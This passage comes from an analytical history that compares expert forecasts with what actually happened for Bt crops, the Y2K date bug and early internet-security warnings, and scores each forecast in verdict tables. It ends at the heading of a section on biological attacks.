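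The office was also right about insects. Some companies were adding a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) to crops so that the plants would make a protein that kills caterpillars. Farmers had sprayed Bt for decades, but the spray breaks down quickly, whereas the modified plants expose insects to the protein all season. The office warned that this could breed resistant insects, and suggested mixing in unprotected plants so that susceptible insects would survive. American regulators later required plots of ordinary crops for the same reason. Several pests had still evolved resistance by about 2010, including pink bollworm in India and corn rootworm in Iowa. The office had treated the possible loss of Bt mainly as a commercial problem, since farmers were using less of it. It did not foresee that most American maize and cotton would come to contain the gene.

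Its main concern about herbicide-resistant crops was that the resistance genes would spread to related weeds. This has happened in a few places, but most of the resistant weeds that now trouble American farmers evolved resistance on their own under repeated spraying with one herbicide, glyphosate.

Two of the office's other judgements cannot be scored. It thought ice-minus bacteria were unlikely to alter rainfall even if farmers used them widely, which farmers never did. It also called unforeseen ecological consequences over 10 to 50 years "probably inevitable", a claim too vague to be proved wrong.

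### Verdicts

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened | Precautions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg's committee, 1974 | Engineered plasmids might spread antibiotic resistance or toxins among bacteria | Natural plasmids spread resistance widely; no known outbreak from an engineered one | Pause, then containment, parts of which remain | Ability: about right. Event and size: no definite claim |
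| Berg's committee, 1974 | *E. coli* carrying tumour virus DNA might spread and cause cancer | Live bacteria carrying polyoma DNA did not infect mice; no known human cases | Pause, then containment, which regulators relaxed from 1978 | Ability: too high for K-12. Event and size: no definite claim |
| Asilomar participants, 1975 | Work with toxin genes and highly dangerous microbes is too risky for existing laboratories | Laboratories deferred it and later did it under containment | Deferral and strict containment | Ability, event and size: cannot be scored |
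| Office of Technology Assessment, 1988 | With review, small field tests over the next several years will cause no widespread or uncontrollable problem | None known from hundreds of trials | Case-by-case review | Event: about right, as an all-clear that assumed review |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1988 | Crops that make the Bt protein could breed resistant insects | Several pests had evolved resistance by about 2010 | Plots of unprotected crops | Ability: about right. Event and size: no definite claim |

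## The Y2K computer date problem

Programmers could test their fears about the year 2000 more directly than biologists could test theirs about recombinant DNA. They could set a computer's clock to the last minute of 1999 and watch what happened. The fault they were looking for dated from the 1950s, when memory was expensive and programmers began storing years as two digits. Few of them expected their programs to last until 2000. A program that calculates the age of someone born in 1935 would do this:

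- in 1999: 99 − 35 = 64
- in 2000: 00 − 35 = −35

A pension system that calculated someone's age as minus 35 might stop, or it might keep running and pay the wrong amount. According to *Were the Y2K Preparations in Vain?*, one New York man was charged a $91,000 late fee on a rented video, which is roughly what a shop charging $2.50 a day would bill for a tape 100 years overdue.

Programs that handled future dates would fail before 2000. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, had worked in 1986 for a bank that was installing accounting software with two-digit years. In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) recalled his manager's warning that the software would fail first on six-month deposits, about half a year before the date change, then on three-month deposits and finally on current accounts. The bank refused to change its plans, and the manager resigned. The bank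 later had to spend a fortune on repairs.

The best repair was to store all four digits of the year. Where that was impractical, programmers could make the software treat 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050 and 51 to 99 as 1951 to 1999 (The Conversation). Most of the cost came from finding the faults and testing the repairs. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a Commerce Department study, reports that the railway company Union Pacific expected to need 100 people for a year to convert 12 million lines of code.

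People also worried about embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as pumps and traffic lights. Many contain a clock and measure intervals by subtracting one time from another. A chip that was timing something at midnight could go wrong, while an identical chip switched on a minute later might work normally. Nobody knew how many of these chips controlled anything important.

### What experts forecast

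Auditors as well as consultants warned about business software. *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warned that at their current pace federal agencies would not repair all their essential systems in time. By January 1999 forecasters expected half of Japan's companies and 15% of American ones to suffer a failure in an essential system, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'*. Forecasters at the time usually expected 2 to 3% of embedded chips to fail.

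The most alarming forecasts concerned electricity, because almost everything else depends on it. Some organisations expected power to fail across whole regions or countries, though the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up under the United Nations, says there was never a consensus on how likely this was. In early 1999 a special committee of the US Senate called talk of the death of civilisation greatly exaggerated. Baptist Press' *Y2K 'very real,' more effort needed to avert disruptions* (1999) reported that the committee still expected serious disruption unless preparations increased.

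Edward Yardeni, chief economist at Deutsche Bank's American securities business, put the odds of a severe global recession at 30% in the summer of 1997 and had doubled them within a year, according to American Banker's *Economist Warns of Recession from Year-2000 Bug*. By July 1998 his estimate was 70%. American Banker's *Deutsche Bank Economist Sees 70% Chance Year-2000 Glitch Will Cause* (1998) reports that he thought banks might cut off credit to companies with unprepared computers, and that American output could fall by 5% over one to two years. Most economists expected a loss of only 0.2 or 0.3% of American output, according to a speech by John Koskinen, head of the White House's Y2K council, reported in Everything Zoomer's *U.S. expert nixes Y2K recession* (2006).

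Official forecasts grew calmer as repairs progressed. In November 1999 Koskinen told Congress that American power, telephone, financial and transport networks would make a successful transition, according to International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999). Brown and Campbell predicted at most a passing effect on economic growth. A few sceptics, including the Australian journalist Stewart Fist and the Australian economist John Quiggin, had gone further and argued that most of the repairs were unnecessary.

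### Anderson's survey

Anderson started out worried. In 1996 the possibility of chaos was one of his reasons for buying a secluded country house with a well and a wood-fired stove. In July 1998 he gave colleagues these odds for Britain, which he thought typical of engineers working on the problem:

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| Serious national disruption, such as a power cut of more than 48 hours | 5% |
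| Lesser disruption, such as failures of some local utilities | 15% |
| Indirect disruption from business failures overseas | 60% |
| No measurable damage to the economy | 20% |

Cambridge University then checked its own equipment. Its 150 or so departments, institutes and colleges include laboratories, medical clinics and the equivalent of small hotels, so they resemble a broad sample of small and medium-sized businesses. Most of their systems were fine. Many of the faulty ones were personal computers that only needed the date reset by hand. Others, such as a heart recorder whose tapes doctors interpret straight away, would show a wrong date that nobody used. The university had to replace some radiation counters, two door-entry systems and three burglar alarms, but none of these faults would have been catastrophic. Anderson pointed out that if an electronic door system fails, somebody can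 fit an ordinary lock in half an hour.

Anderson concluded that the average small business owner, who was doing nothing about the problem, was behaving rationally. The survey probably overstated the number of faults, because some departments used it to ask for new equipment, including a microwave oven. But Anderson excluded the expensive machines, such as magnetic resonance scanners, for which manufacturers had already supplied corrected software. His results show that a small organisation could safely do little itself, provided its suppliers had corrected their products.

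Anderson published this three weeks before the date change, when he was still worried about large companies. He had seen enough banking systems to know that some could not be repaired quickly. He wrote that the collapse of a well-known company would not surprise him, but no such collapse followed.

### What it cost and what broke

Estimates of the total cost vary widely, partly because companies often replaced old computers they would soon have replaced anyway. In 1996 the consultancy Gartner forecast a worldwide cost of $300 billion to $600 billion. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, collected most of the later estimates below.

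| Source of the estimate | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | about $100 billion | – |
| International Data Corporation, a market research company | $134 billion | $320 billion |
| Gartner | $150–225 billion | – |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | – | $500 billion |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | – | $200 billion, private organisations only |

The Senate committee found hundreds of reported failures but no serious disruption. Some Medicare payments were late, an American spy satellite system lost part of its service, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. Abroad, a fault at a Ukrainian nuclear power station cut electricity generation by 45%, and a failed boiler pump left 8,900 people in Russia's far east without heat. The committee considered its sources reliable but could not check the reports itself. Repairs caused some of the problems. In Milwaukee,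 new software meant to prevent date errors filled the government pages of the telephone directory with mistakes.

The true number of failures was certainly higher, since companies had no reason to publicize them. Thirty-two countries told the international centre that they had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Surveys found computer failures at about 5% of private firms in Britain and more than 15% of small businesses in France. Failures were fairly common, but people usually fixed or worked around them before customers noticed.

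Wrong answers were more dangerous than crashes because nobody knew to fix them. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome before staff discovered the fault in May 2000.

The predicted recession did not come either. The American economy grew by more than 4% in 1999. In *The Federal Reserve's Semiannual Report on the Economy and Monetary Policy*, Greenspan (2000) saw little evidence in February that it was slowing. Date failures did not cause the mild recession of 2001.

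Tests in the last three months of 1999 pointed to a failure rate of 0.001% for embedded chips, 2,000 to 3,000 times lower than the earlier forecast. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, chips that did fail often caused missing management information rather than an interruption of service.

### The places that did little

The Senate committee judged that the money was well spent, but it had spent two years urging people to prepare. The best evidence against its view comes from places that did much less. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italy repaired only critical systems. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Paraguay's Y2K coordinator had said the government would have to declare martial law. Italy and Paraguay had no serious failures, and neither did the many schools and small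 firms that had not prepared.

Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, concluded from this that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. He thought most organisations should have chosen "fix on failure", waiting for something to break and then repairing it. He made an exception for systems that must run continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation computer. About 10% of businesses in one 1999 survey were already using fix on failure for equipment with embedded chips.

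Quiggin also argued that the evidence was decisive by the middle of 1999. Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, as programs began handling dates in 2000. No critical system was known to have failed, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. The inference is reasonable but a little too strong. If forecasters had expected three critical failures in 1999, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none. Seeing none was therefore compatible with about six later failures (3 × 65 ÷ 35), which is still far from a collapse of civilisation. However, this calculation assumes that early failures were like later ones. Brown and Campbell thought the early ones mostly affected forecasting and scheduling, which a business can manage without for a while.

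Defenders of the spending have given three explanations for the quiet new year in unprepared places.

**Other people's repairs protected late starters.** The evidence for this is good where organisations had bought standard products. *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* (2000), a news article reprinted by the Cult Education Institute, reports that manufacturers corrected their software for every customer and that Motorola helped its Asian suppliers find faults. Late starters also paid less, because good automatic tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from $1–2 in 1996 to a few pennies by the end. Many late countries did a great deal in the last two months or set their computers' clocks back.

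Quiggin replied that if borrowing other people's work was so effective, Australia should have done the same. That is a fair point about a single country or firm, but somebody had to write the corrections first. A better reason to doubt this explanation is that some businesses did not install the corrections and so were not protected by them. Shops that had skipped a free update to their payment software charged customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland that had not updated its accounting program could not open its accounts. Both cases are direct evidence of what happened to unrepaired systems, and in both the damage was real but minor.

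**Lower dependence on computers** is a plausible explanation for poor countries, but not for Italy, where computers were everywhere, or for small firms in rich countries. John Hamre, the US deputy defence secretary, admitted that Pentagon analysts may have wrongly assumed that the rest of the world worked like the United States. The International Y2K Cooperation Center compared spending in 50 countries, adjusted for the number of automated systems in each. Its index still ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, so the number of computers alone cannot account for the gap in spending. Forecasters had specifically predicted trouble in poor countries, so they were wrong about those countries even if this explanation is true.

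**The strongest defence of the repairs is that tests found serious faults.** Tests at some electric power plants found errors that could have forced a shutdown. In a comment on Quiggin's blog post *The misallocation of scepticism* (John Q, 2006), a former Y2K auditor named Nathan Williams wrote that he had seen about 10,000 separate date faults in eight months, mostly in software from large businesses and financial firms. Most would not have crashed a computer, and Williams considered them "noise" among the other faults in software. In a comment on a later post, an engineer described faults that would have affected a company testing samples for millions of patients in Queensland. Those samples spoil, so a backlog would have been hard to clear. These comments are personal recollections, but the date was certain to arrive, so a system that failed with its clock set forward would almost certainly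 have failed on the day.

Fix on failure works when an organisation can survive without a system for longer than the repair takes. A college can go back to writing cheques by hand, but a bank might not last a week without its accounts, and changing its main software can take years. Almost no large bank or welfare agency skipped its repairs, so there is no comparison to show what would have happened without them. Looking back after 25 years in *Y2K*, Quiggin accepted that the repairs had succeeded in large organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates.

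Whether most of the money was wasted therefore remains unsettled. The 500 largest American companies and the federal government accounted for at least $43 billion of the roughly $100 billion spent in the United States. Some of that went on trivial checks, but much of it went on systems for which there are no similar unprepared systems to compare. International Data Corporation estimated after the event that exaggeration had cost $70 billion worldwide, as Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald*. That is a large amount of waste, but only about 22% of the company's estimate of total spending.

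### Why the forecasts ran high

Quiggin's explanation starts with the incentives of managers in large organisations. A manager who proposed waiting for failures would get little credit for the savings and all the blame if something broke. Proposing to check everything carried almost no risk, because the prevented-harm problem worked in the forecaster's favour and a quiet new year would look like proof that the checks had worked.

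The threat of lawsuits gave companies another reason to be cautious. American juries have little sympathy for companies that ignore a known risk, and the Y2K problem was widely known. Lawyers also made it harder to find out how serious the danger was. When Cambridge departments asked suppliers whether their equipment would work, the replies were so full of legal disclaimers that they were useless. In a 1999 survey, 22% of firms said they were better prepared than their lawyers allowed them to say. Analysts who relied on public statements would have underestimated how ready those firms were.

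This fear of litigation can explain only part of the alarm. Quiggin thought it helped explain why the alarm was confined to English-speaking countries, but Sweden ranked first in the international spending index, and some analysts told the Senate committee that Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per person as the United States.

Some forecasters had a commercial interest in the problem. Howard Rubin surveyed 100 large American companies in a study sponsored by Cap Gemini, a computer services company. From the share that had no detailed plans yet, he calculated that up to 45% of the American economy might be exposed, according to Tech Monitor. This estimate rests on the assumption that companies without a finished plan would still be unprepared at the deadline. Anderson had seen similar research in earlier decades, when computer makers sponsored papers claiming that an average firm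 could not survive for long without its computers. An IRA bomb at Bishopsgate in London later destroyed the systems of hundreds of firms, and reportedly none went out of business.

Journalists added to the bias. They covered Anderson's warnings heavily in 1997 and 1998, but by December 1999 they found his reassurance boring. Officials had an incentive to prevent panic and runs on banks, so many outsiders dismissed their optimism. The international centre found that the national coordinators' forecasts were nearly always more accurate than those of outside bodies. The centre was judging its own network, but its explanation is credible. Coordinators knew what a "failure" in a particular machine would do, and they expected to be held accountable if their forecasts proved too optimistic.

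### Verdicts

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened | Precautions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 1998, and the Senate committee, early 1999 | Without faster repairs, business and government software will cause serious disruption | Tests found many faults; the failures that remained were mostly minor | About $100 billion of American spending, including repairs and replacements | Ability: about right. Event: about right for some large systems, too high for most small firms. Size: cannot be scored nationally |
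| Forecasters cited by the Senate committee, 1998–1999 | 2 to 3% of embedded chips will fail | Late tests pointed to 0.001%, and few failures interrupted a service | Tests and some replacements | Ability: about right for a few devices. Event and size: too high |
| Some organisations, late 1990s | Power will fail across regions or countries | No such failure, even where preparation was late or slight | Repairs, extra staff and manual operation | Ability: cannot be scored. Event and size: too high |
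| Yardeni, July 1998 | 70% chance of a severe global recession; American output could fall 5% | Growth continued, and countries that prepared little suffered no such damage | Repairs, many of them after the forecast | Event: too high, judged by the unprepared countries and not by one outcome alone. Size: too high |
| Anderson, December 1999 | Small and medium-sized British organisations face little direct risk | About 5% of private firms had computer failures, with no known widespread harm | Suppliers' corrections and some local repairs | Event and size: about right, as an all-clear |
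| Koskinen and the Commerce Department, November 1999 | Main American networks will cope; any effect on growth will be brief | Both proved correct | Most repairs were complete | Event and size: about right, as an all-clear after repairs |

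## Early warnings about internet security

Unlike the Y2K fault, which had a fixed date, computer intruders choose when to attack and look for another way in when someone closes the first. Experts on internet security therefore had to predict the behaviour of people as well as machines. Between 1988 and 2012 they made three main claims: that most computers were insecure and intruders would exploit them, that the internet itself would fail, and that an attack would kill many people or paralyse a country.

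Early warnings often combined claims about existing weaknesses with predictions of disaster. In 1991 the security consultant Winn Schwartau told Congress that government and business computers were practically defenceless. The Journal of Information Warfare's *Winn Schwartau* credits him with coining "electronic Pearl Harbor" in the same testimony, a reference to Japan's surprise attack on the American fleet in 1941. Anyone with a modem could check whether the computers were defenceless, but Schwartau gave no date for the attack he predicted.

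### Insecure computers

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It infected the same machines repeatedly until they stopped working. Newspapers reported that it had hit 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. The programmer Paul Graham, who watched colleagues produce that number, later explained that they had guessed that the network had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected 10% of them.

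One of the worm's methods was a buffer overflow. A program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for incoming data, the attacker sends more than fits, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, including the address of the next instruction. The computer then runs the attacker's code. Programmers already knew they could prevent this by checking the length of the data.

The Pentagon's research agency responded within weeks by funding an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University. It also sponsored the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991), whose expert committee expected break-ins and failures to become more common and more disruptive. The committee complained that manufacturers left out known protections because few customers outside defence and banking demanded them. In 1994 the Office of Technology Assessment said that government limits on encryption were holding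 back the safeguards that networks needed.

The best-known warning came in May 1998, when L0pht, a group of seven Boston hackers who looked for security flaws, testified to the Senate under nicknames such as Mudge and Space Rogue. *Weak Computer Security in Government* (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, 1998), the hearing transcript, quotes one of them as saying that experts had claimed it would take thousands of years to uncover a Windows NT password. L0pht's program did it in days, and sometimes hours.

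Officials were calmer. CBS News reported that the Federal Aviation Administration answered criticism of its systems by saying there was no evidence that computer attacks had been "anything other than common vandalism".

Much of the data behind the warnings was poor. For example, hundreds of articles cited a figure of 250,000 break-ins at the Defense Department in 1995. In *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* (*Issues in Science and Technology*), the sceptic George Smith traced the figure to about 500 reported incidents. Officials believed only 0.2% of intrusions were reported, so they divided 500 by 0.002. The investigator who had led the department's best-known hacking case called the result bogus, because even the 500 included users' mistakes and harmless queries.

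The Defense Department could only guess at the number of real intrusions, but its own tests gave solid evidence that attackers could break into its computers. GAO reported in 1996 that testers had attacked about 38,000 military computers since 1992 and got into 65% of them, and that the staff responsible had noticed only about 4% of the successful attacks.

Over the next two decades, large attacks confirmed it:

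| Attack | Reach | Estimated damage |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red worm, 2001 | About 359,000 servers within 14 hours | About $2.6 billion |
| Slammer worm, 2003 | At least 75,000 machines, most of them within ten minutes | About $1 billion |
| MyDoom worm, 2004 | Up to one in twelve emails at its peak | $38 billion, by one much-repeated estimate |
| WannaCry, 2017 | More than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries | $4–8 billion |
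| NotPetya, 2017 | Companies worldwide, through infected Ukrainian accounting software | About $10 billion |

The damage figures are uncertain, especially for the worms, because consultancies mostly multiplied a guessed number of infected machines by an assumed cost for each. The technical record is more reliable. Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry all used buffer overflows, up to 29 years after the Morris worm did. The vendor had released a patch one month before Code Red, six months before Slammer and two months before WannaCry.

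Smaller crimes together now cost more each year than any single attack in the table, except perhaps MyDoom. Americans reported $20.877 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). In 2015 the total was about $1.1 billion. But these losses only partly support the experts' warnings about insecure computers. Fraud made up $17.7 billion of the 2025 total, and most fraud works by deceiving a person, which better software would only partly prevent.

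Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is closer to what the early forecasters had in mind. The FBI received more than 3,600 ransomware complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $32.3 million, or about $9,000 per complaint. Security Point Break (2026) reports the FBI's caution that the loss figure is too low, because many victims leave out lost business and the cost of repairs. UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, put the cost of a single ransomware attack in 2024 at about $3 billion, more than 90 times the FBI's national total for 2025.

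### The collapse of the internet

Bob Metcalfe, who co-invented the Ethernet standard for connecting computers, made the most testable forecast of the period. In December 1995 he wrote in the magazine *InfoWorld* that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse". According to Elon University's archive of early internet predictions, he gave eleven reasons, including that flat monthly fees could never pay for the capacity that growth required and that security breaches would drive serious users away.

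Metcalfe had been predicting "gigalapses", outages that would each lose a billion user-hours. The largest failure of 1996 was probably a 19-hour outage at America Online, which had about six million customers, for a loss of about 114 million user-hours. In April 1997 Metcalfe ate his column with a spoon in front of about 1,000 people, as he told a mailing list of network operators in *Eating My Collapse Column* (Metcalfe, 1997). He admitted he had been wrong about 1996 but thought the operators had been lucky.

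Metcalfe's errors explain his failed forecast better than luck does. The networking specialist Scott Bradner pointed out in *Was Bob a year too early?* (1997) that the internet is a collection of separate companies' networks, so one or more can have serious trouble without taking down the rest. Metcalfe also misjudged investment. Telephone companies laid so much cable in the late 1990s that much of it sat unused when the boom ended.

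Mudge agreed with the committee's chairman that the seven members of L0pht could make the internet unusable for the whole country within 30 minutes. He added that one of them could do it with "just a few packets" and that operators would need days to work out what had happened. The attack would have cut the big carriers off from one another. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and the neighbours generally accept the announcement as true, so a false one can send traffic to the wrong place or nowhere.

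Earlier failures had already provided evidence for this. In April 1997, eleven days after Metcalfe's message to the operators, a small company's faulty router advertised itself as the best route to much of the internet, misdirecting traffic for hours. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist who testified alongside L0pht, mentioned two older cases in which a local fault had spread through an entire network: the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, in 1980, and AT&T's long-distance telephone system in 1990. Later, in 2008, Pakistan's attempt to block YouTube within the country made the site unreachable in much of the world for about two hours.

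These incidents show that large partial failures were possible, but not that seven people could have kept the whole American internet down for days, because operators found each fault and worked around it. Nobody is known to have tried L0pht's full attack. In 2002 attackers flooded all thirteen root servers of the internet's address system, and most users didn't notice.

### Mass death and national paralysis

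President Clinton appointed the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection to study attacks on power, banking and other essential services. Its report, *Critical Foundations* (1997), described no evidence of an impending crippling attack and "no electronic disaster around the corner". But it also said that the capability to do harm was real and growing fast, and that a command sent to a power station's computer could be as devastating as a backpack full of explosives.

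Fifteen years later, Leon Panetta, the US defence secretary, gave a less restrained warning. In *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, Panetta (2012) said attackers could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate water supplies or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. He said several such attacks at once, combined with a physical attack, could be a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would kill people and paralyse the nation. He gave no probability or timeframe, though he called the present "a pre-9/11 moment".

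His main example was Shamoon, a virus that had just ruined more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. The attack was serious, but the company kept pumping oil.

Experiments and later attacks confirmed parts of the claim that hackers could damage physical infrastructure. In 2007 engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a large diesel generator by sending commands to its circuit breakers. The Stuxnet worm, probably an American and Israeli weapon, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. In December 2015 hackers who had spent months inside the networks of three Ukrainian power companies took over the operators' screens and opened circuit breakers, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within six hours.

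A second attack in December 2016 cut about a fifth of Kyiv's power for an hour. Analysts at Dragos, an industrial security company, later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable protective equipment so that restoring power would damage the grid. The attempt failed because of mistakes in the attackers' code.

By the end of 2025, no cyberattack was known to have killed large numbers of people at once or paralysed a country. Some have probably killed people gradually. In 2023, Hannah Neprash and colleagues at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals had led to the deaths of 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021. Those deaths were spread over many hospitals, and no single attack looked like a disaster on the scale Panetta had warned of.

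### The sceptics and their critics

In *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2011), the communication scholar Sean Lawson assumed for the sake of argument that hackers could destroy essential services, and asked whether society would then collapse. He looked back to the air-power theorists of the 1920s, who had expected bombing to paralyse industrial countries because their parts were so interdependent. The bombing of the Second World War caused terrible destruction but little panic. By the day after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, survivors had restored power to some areas and cleared the tram lines into the city.

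Lawson also looked at the accidental blackout of August 2003, which cut off 50 million people in the United States and Canada for up to two days and cost $4 billion to $10 billion. New Yorkers directed traffic themselves, and crime did not rise. Lawson thought the blackout had caused few deaths if any, and cited one count of eleven. That count was too low, because in 2012 the epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell compared death records with normal days and found about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone. The higher toll doesn't contradict his argument that people cope without panicking, but people die when lifts, air conditioning and medical equipment stop, even if everyone stays calm. A two-day blackout is also weak evidence about the effects of one that lasts for months.

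In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013), the political scientist Thomas Rid argued that an act of war must be potentially lethal, make an opponent do something, and serve a political purpose. No known cyberattack met all three conditions, so he classed them as sabotage, espionage or subversion. John Stone, a specialist in war studies, replied that force doesn't have to kill anyone to be an act of war, since an air force that destroys an empty factory has still used force. Much of this dispute is about definitions, and Rid's conclusion would stand even if sabotage cost a country hundreds of billions of dollars.

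Whether the warnings count as correct also depends on how their terms are defined. *Unpacking cyberterrorism discourse* quotes a test that the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed in 2000, under which severe economic loss could be enough for an attack to count as cyberterrorism. NotPetya did enough damage that it might pass this test, but it falls far short of what Panetta described. Amit Yoran, a former US cybersecurity official, stretched the terms further when he said that a "cyber-9/11" had already happened, but so slowly that nobody saw it. His remark supports the claim about insecure computers but not the one about paralysis, because a disaster that nobody notices is not a surprise attack.

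A better reply to the sceptics is that the record is short and comes mostly from peacetime. In an assessment of Russian operations linked to Ukraine, Carnegie Endowment (2022) argued that, given the uncertainty, attacks much more severe than past trends suggested were plausible. Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems when Russia invaded that February, and in 2023 they cut off Ukraine's largest mobile operator for days. Russian missiles did far more damage to the power grid than hackers did. The war is the best test so far of a capable attacker with a strong motive, and it mostly supports the sceptics. However, Ukraine had spent eight years learning to defend itself, with a lot of foreign help.

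Exaggerated warnings may also have done harm. Meinel (2006), in *Hoaxers, Hackers, and Policymakers*, argued that false alarms led the FBI to move resources from terrorism to hackers, which may have contributed to the attacks of September 2001. Nobody can show that the reassigned agents would have found the plot. The case for a second harm, misdirected attention, is stronger. *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, a 2019 study by Lawson and Michael Middleton, describes 25 years of official warnings about physical destruction. It reports that, in the view of many critics, these warnings left the United States focused on the wrong threat when Russian agents interfered in the 2016 election by stealing and publishing emails.

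### Why the plain warnings did better

The 1991 committee had said that computer users were relying on the absence of "malicious people who are both capable and motivated". Thieves soon filled that gap because theft was profitable. But a criminal who locks a company's files needs the company to survive long enough to pay and a working internet to collect the money. Terrorists had a motive for mass killing but found bombs and hijacked aircraft easier, at least before AI models could hack. The states with the best hackers usually preferred spying to sabotage, since blacking out an American city could start a war. This restraint may not last. In 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese hackers had kept access to some essential services for at least five years, apparently for use in a future conflict.

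The claims also differ in how much has to go wrong. Suppose each of 1,000 organisations has a 5% chance of a serious break-in in a given year. About 50 will then have one, and a forecast of "more break-ins" is almost certain to come true. National paralysis requires particular organisations to fail together. If a region's power, telephone, water, banking and hospital systems each have the same 5% chance, the probability that all five fail in the same year is:

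0.05⁵ = about 3 in 10 million

As with the reactor calculations, this is true only if the failures are independent. They aren't, because organisations use the same software. NotPetya hit Ukrainian banks, ministries, power companies and an airport on one day, so the true probability is much higher. But the failures also have to last, and people start repairing things straight away.

Repair work and luck both limited the damage from NotPetya and WannaCry, but forecasters can count only on repair. After the NotPetya attack, the shipping company Maersk reinstalled about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in ten days while its staff handled cargo by hand. By luck, one copy of the data that controlled access to its network survived, on a machine in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before the attack. WannaCry slowed down after a British researcher registered a web address he had found in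 its code, without knowing that this would switch the worm off.

### Correct advice that went unused

The warnings about insecure computers were correct, but they had little effect for years. The hacker group L0pht told the Senate that companies sold insecure software because it was cheaper and nobody held them liable when it failed. According to a summary by the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee (1998), the hackers had told the authorities about the flaw that could bring down the internet, and the authorities had done nothing. Seventeen years later, The Washington Post's *These hackers warned the Internet would become a security disaster. Nobody listened* (2015) still described the warnings as neglected.

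Eight years after *Computers at Risk*, another two-year National Academies study, chaired by the computer scientist Fred Schneider, reached the same diagnosis. It found the country's electronic infrastructure badly conceived and poorly secured, according to *Bracing for guerrilla warfare in cyberspace*. The 1991 committee had also proposed a foundation to develop security standards and test products, but nobody set it up. Congress never made software companies generally liable for security flaws. In 2024, 26 years after L0pht's testimony, the European Union adopted a law that makes them liable for some of the harm.

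Government and industry did follow some of the advice, usually after a loss. The US government relaxed its limits on exporting encryption in 2000. Microsoft made security a priority in 2002, after the Code Red worm, and turned on a firewall by default in Windows in 2004. Worms like Slammer became rarer, so the early warnings may have prevented more harm than the record shows.

Dramatic language did not work any better. In his speech, Panetta asked Congress to pass a bill setting minimum security standards for power plants, water plants and gas pipelines, but the Senate blocked it a month later. In May 2021 criminals got into Colonial Pipeline's network with a stolen password, through an account that did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. The company, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the American east coast, shut its pipeline for five days. The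 government made cybersecurity rules compulsory for major pipelines only after this attack.

The delay had mostly economic causes. Software companies saved money by skipping security work, and their customers paid for the break-ins, a little at a time. According to a later U.S. Senate hearing, Neumann had told the Senate that it might take a "Chernobyl-scale event" to raise awareness enough, but losses that grow by a few billion dollars a year never produce such an event.

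### Verdicts

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened | Precautions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Research Council, 1991 | Computers are widely insecure; break-ins and failures will become more common and disruptive | Worms, ransomware and theft spread worldwide; single attacks cost up to about $10 billion | Response teams and software updates, but little of the structural advice | Ability and event: about right. Size: no figure given |
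| Metcalfe, December 1995 | The internet will collapse catastrophically in 1996 | Outages at single companies, the longest about 19 hours | New capacity, mostly built for profit | Event and size: too high |
| President's commission, 1997 | No crippling attack is imminent, but the capability to do harm is growing | No such attack followed; later attacks damaged machinery and cut off power abroad | Some sharing of information between companies and government | Ability: about right. Event: about right, as a short-term all-clear |
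| L0pht, 1998 | Seven people could make the internet unusable nationwide in 30 minutes, for days | Routing errors caused partial failures lasting hours; no known full attempt | Some checks on routing messages | Ability: about right for partial failures, cannot be scored for the whole network. Event: no claim |
| Schwartau, 1991, and Panetta, 2012 | An attack could amount to an "electronic" or "cyber" Pearl Harbor | None by the end of 2025 | Military cyber units and voluntary standards; compulsory rules came late | Ability: about right for single systems. Event: cannot be scored without a deadline. Size: cannot be scored, though larger disasters did not paralyse whole countries |

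## Biological attacks, from the anthrax warnings of the 1990s to AI

Warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" had no deadline, so nobody can say whether they have failed. Several forecasts of biological terrorism did have deadlines, and some also gave probabilities. But such attacks are so rare that a decade without one is weak evidence about how likely they are. Tests of the abilities an attacker would need have been more informative.

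### Casualty scenarios and sceptical panels

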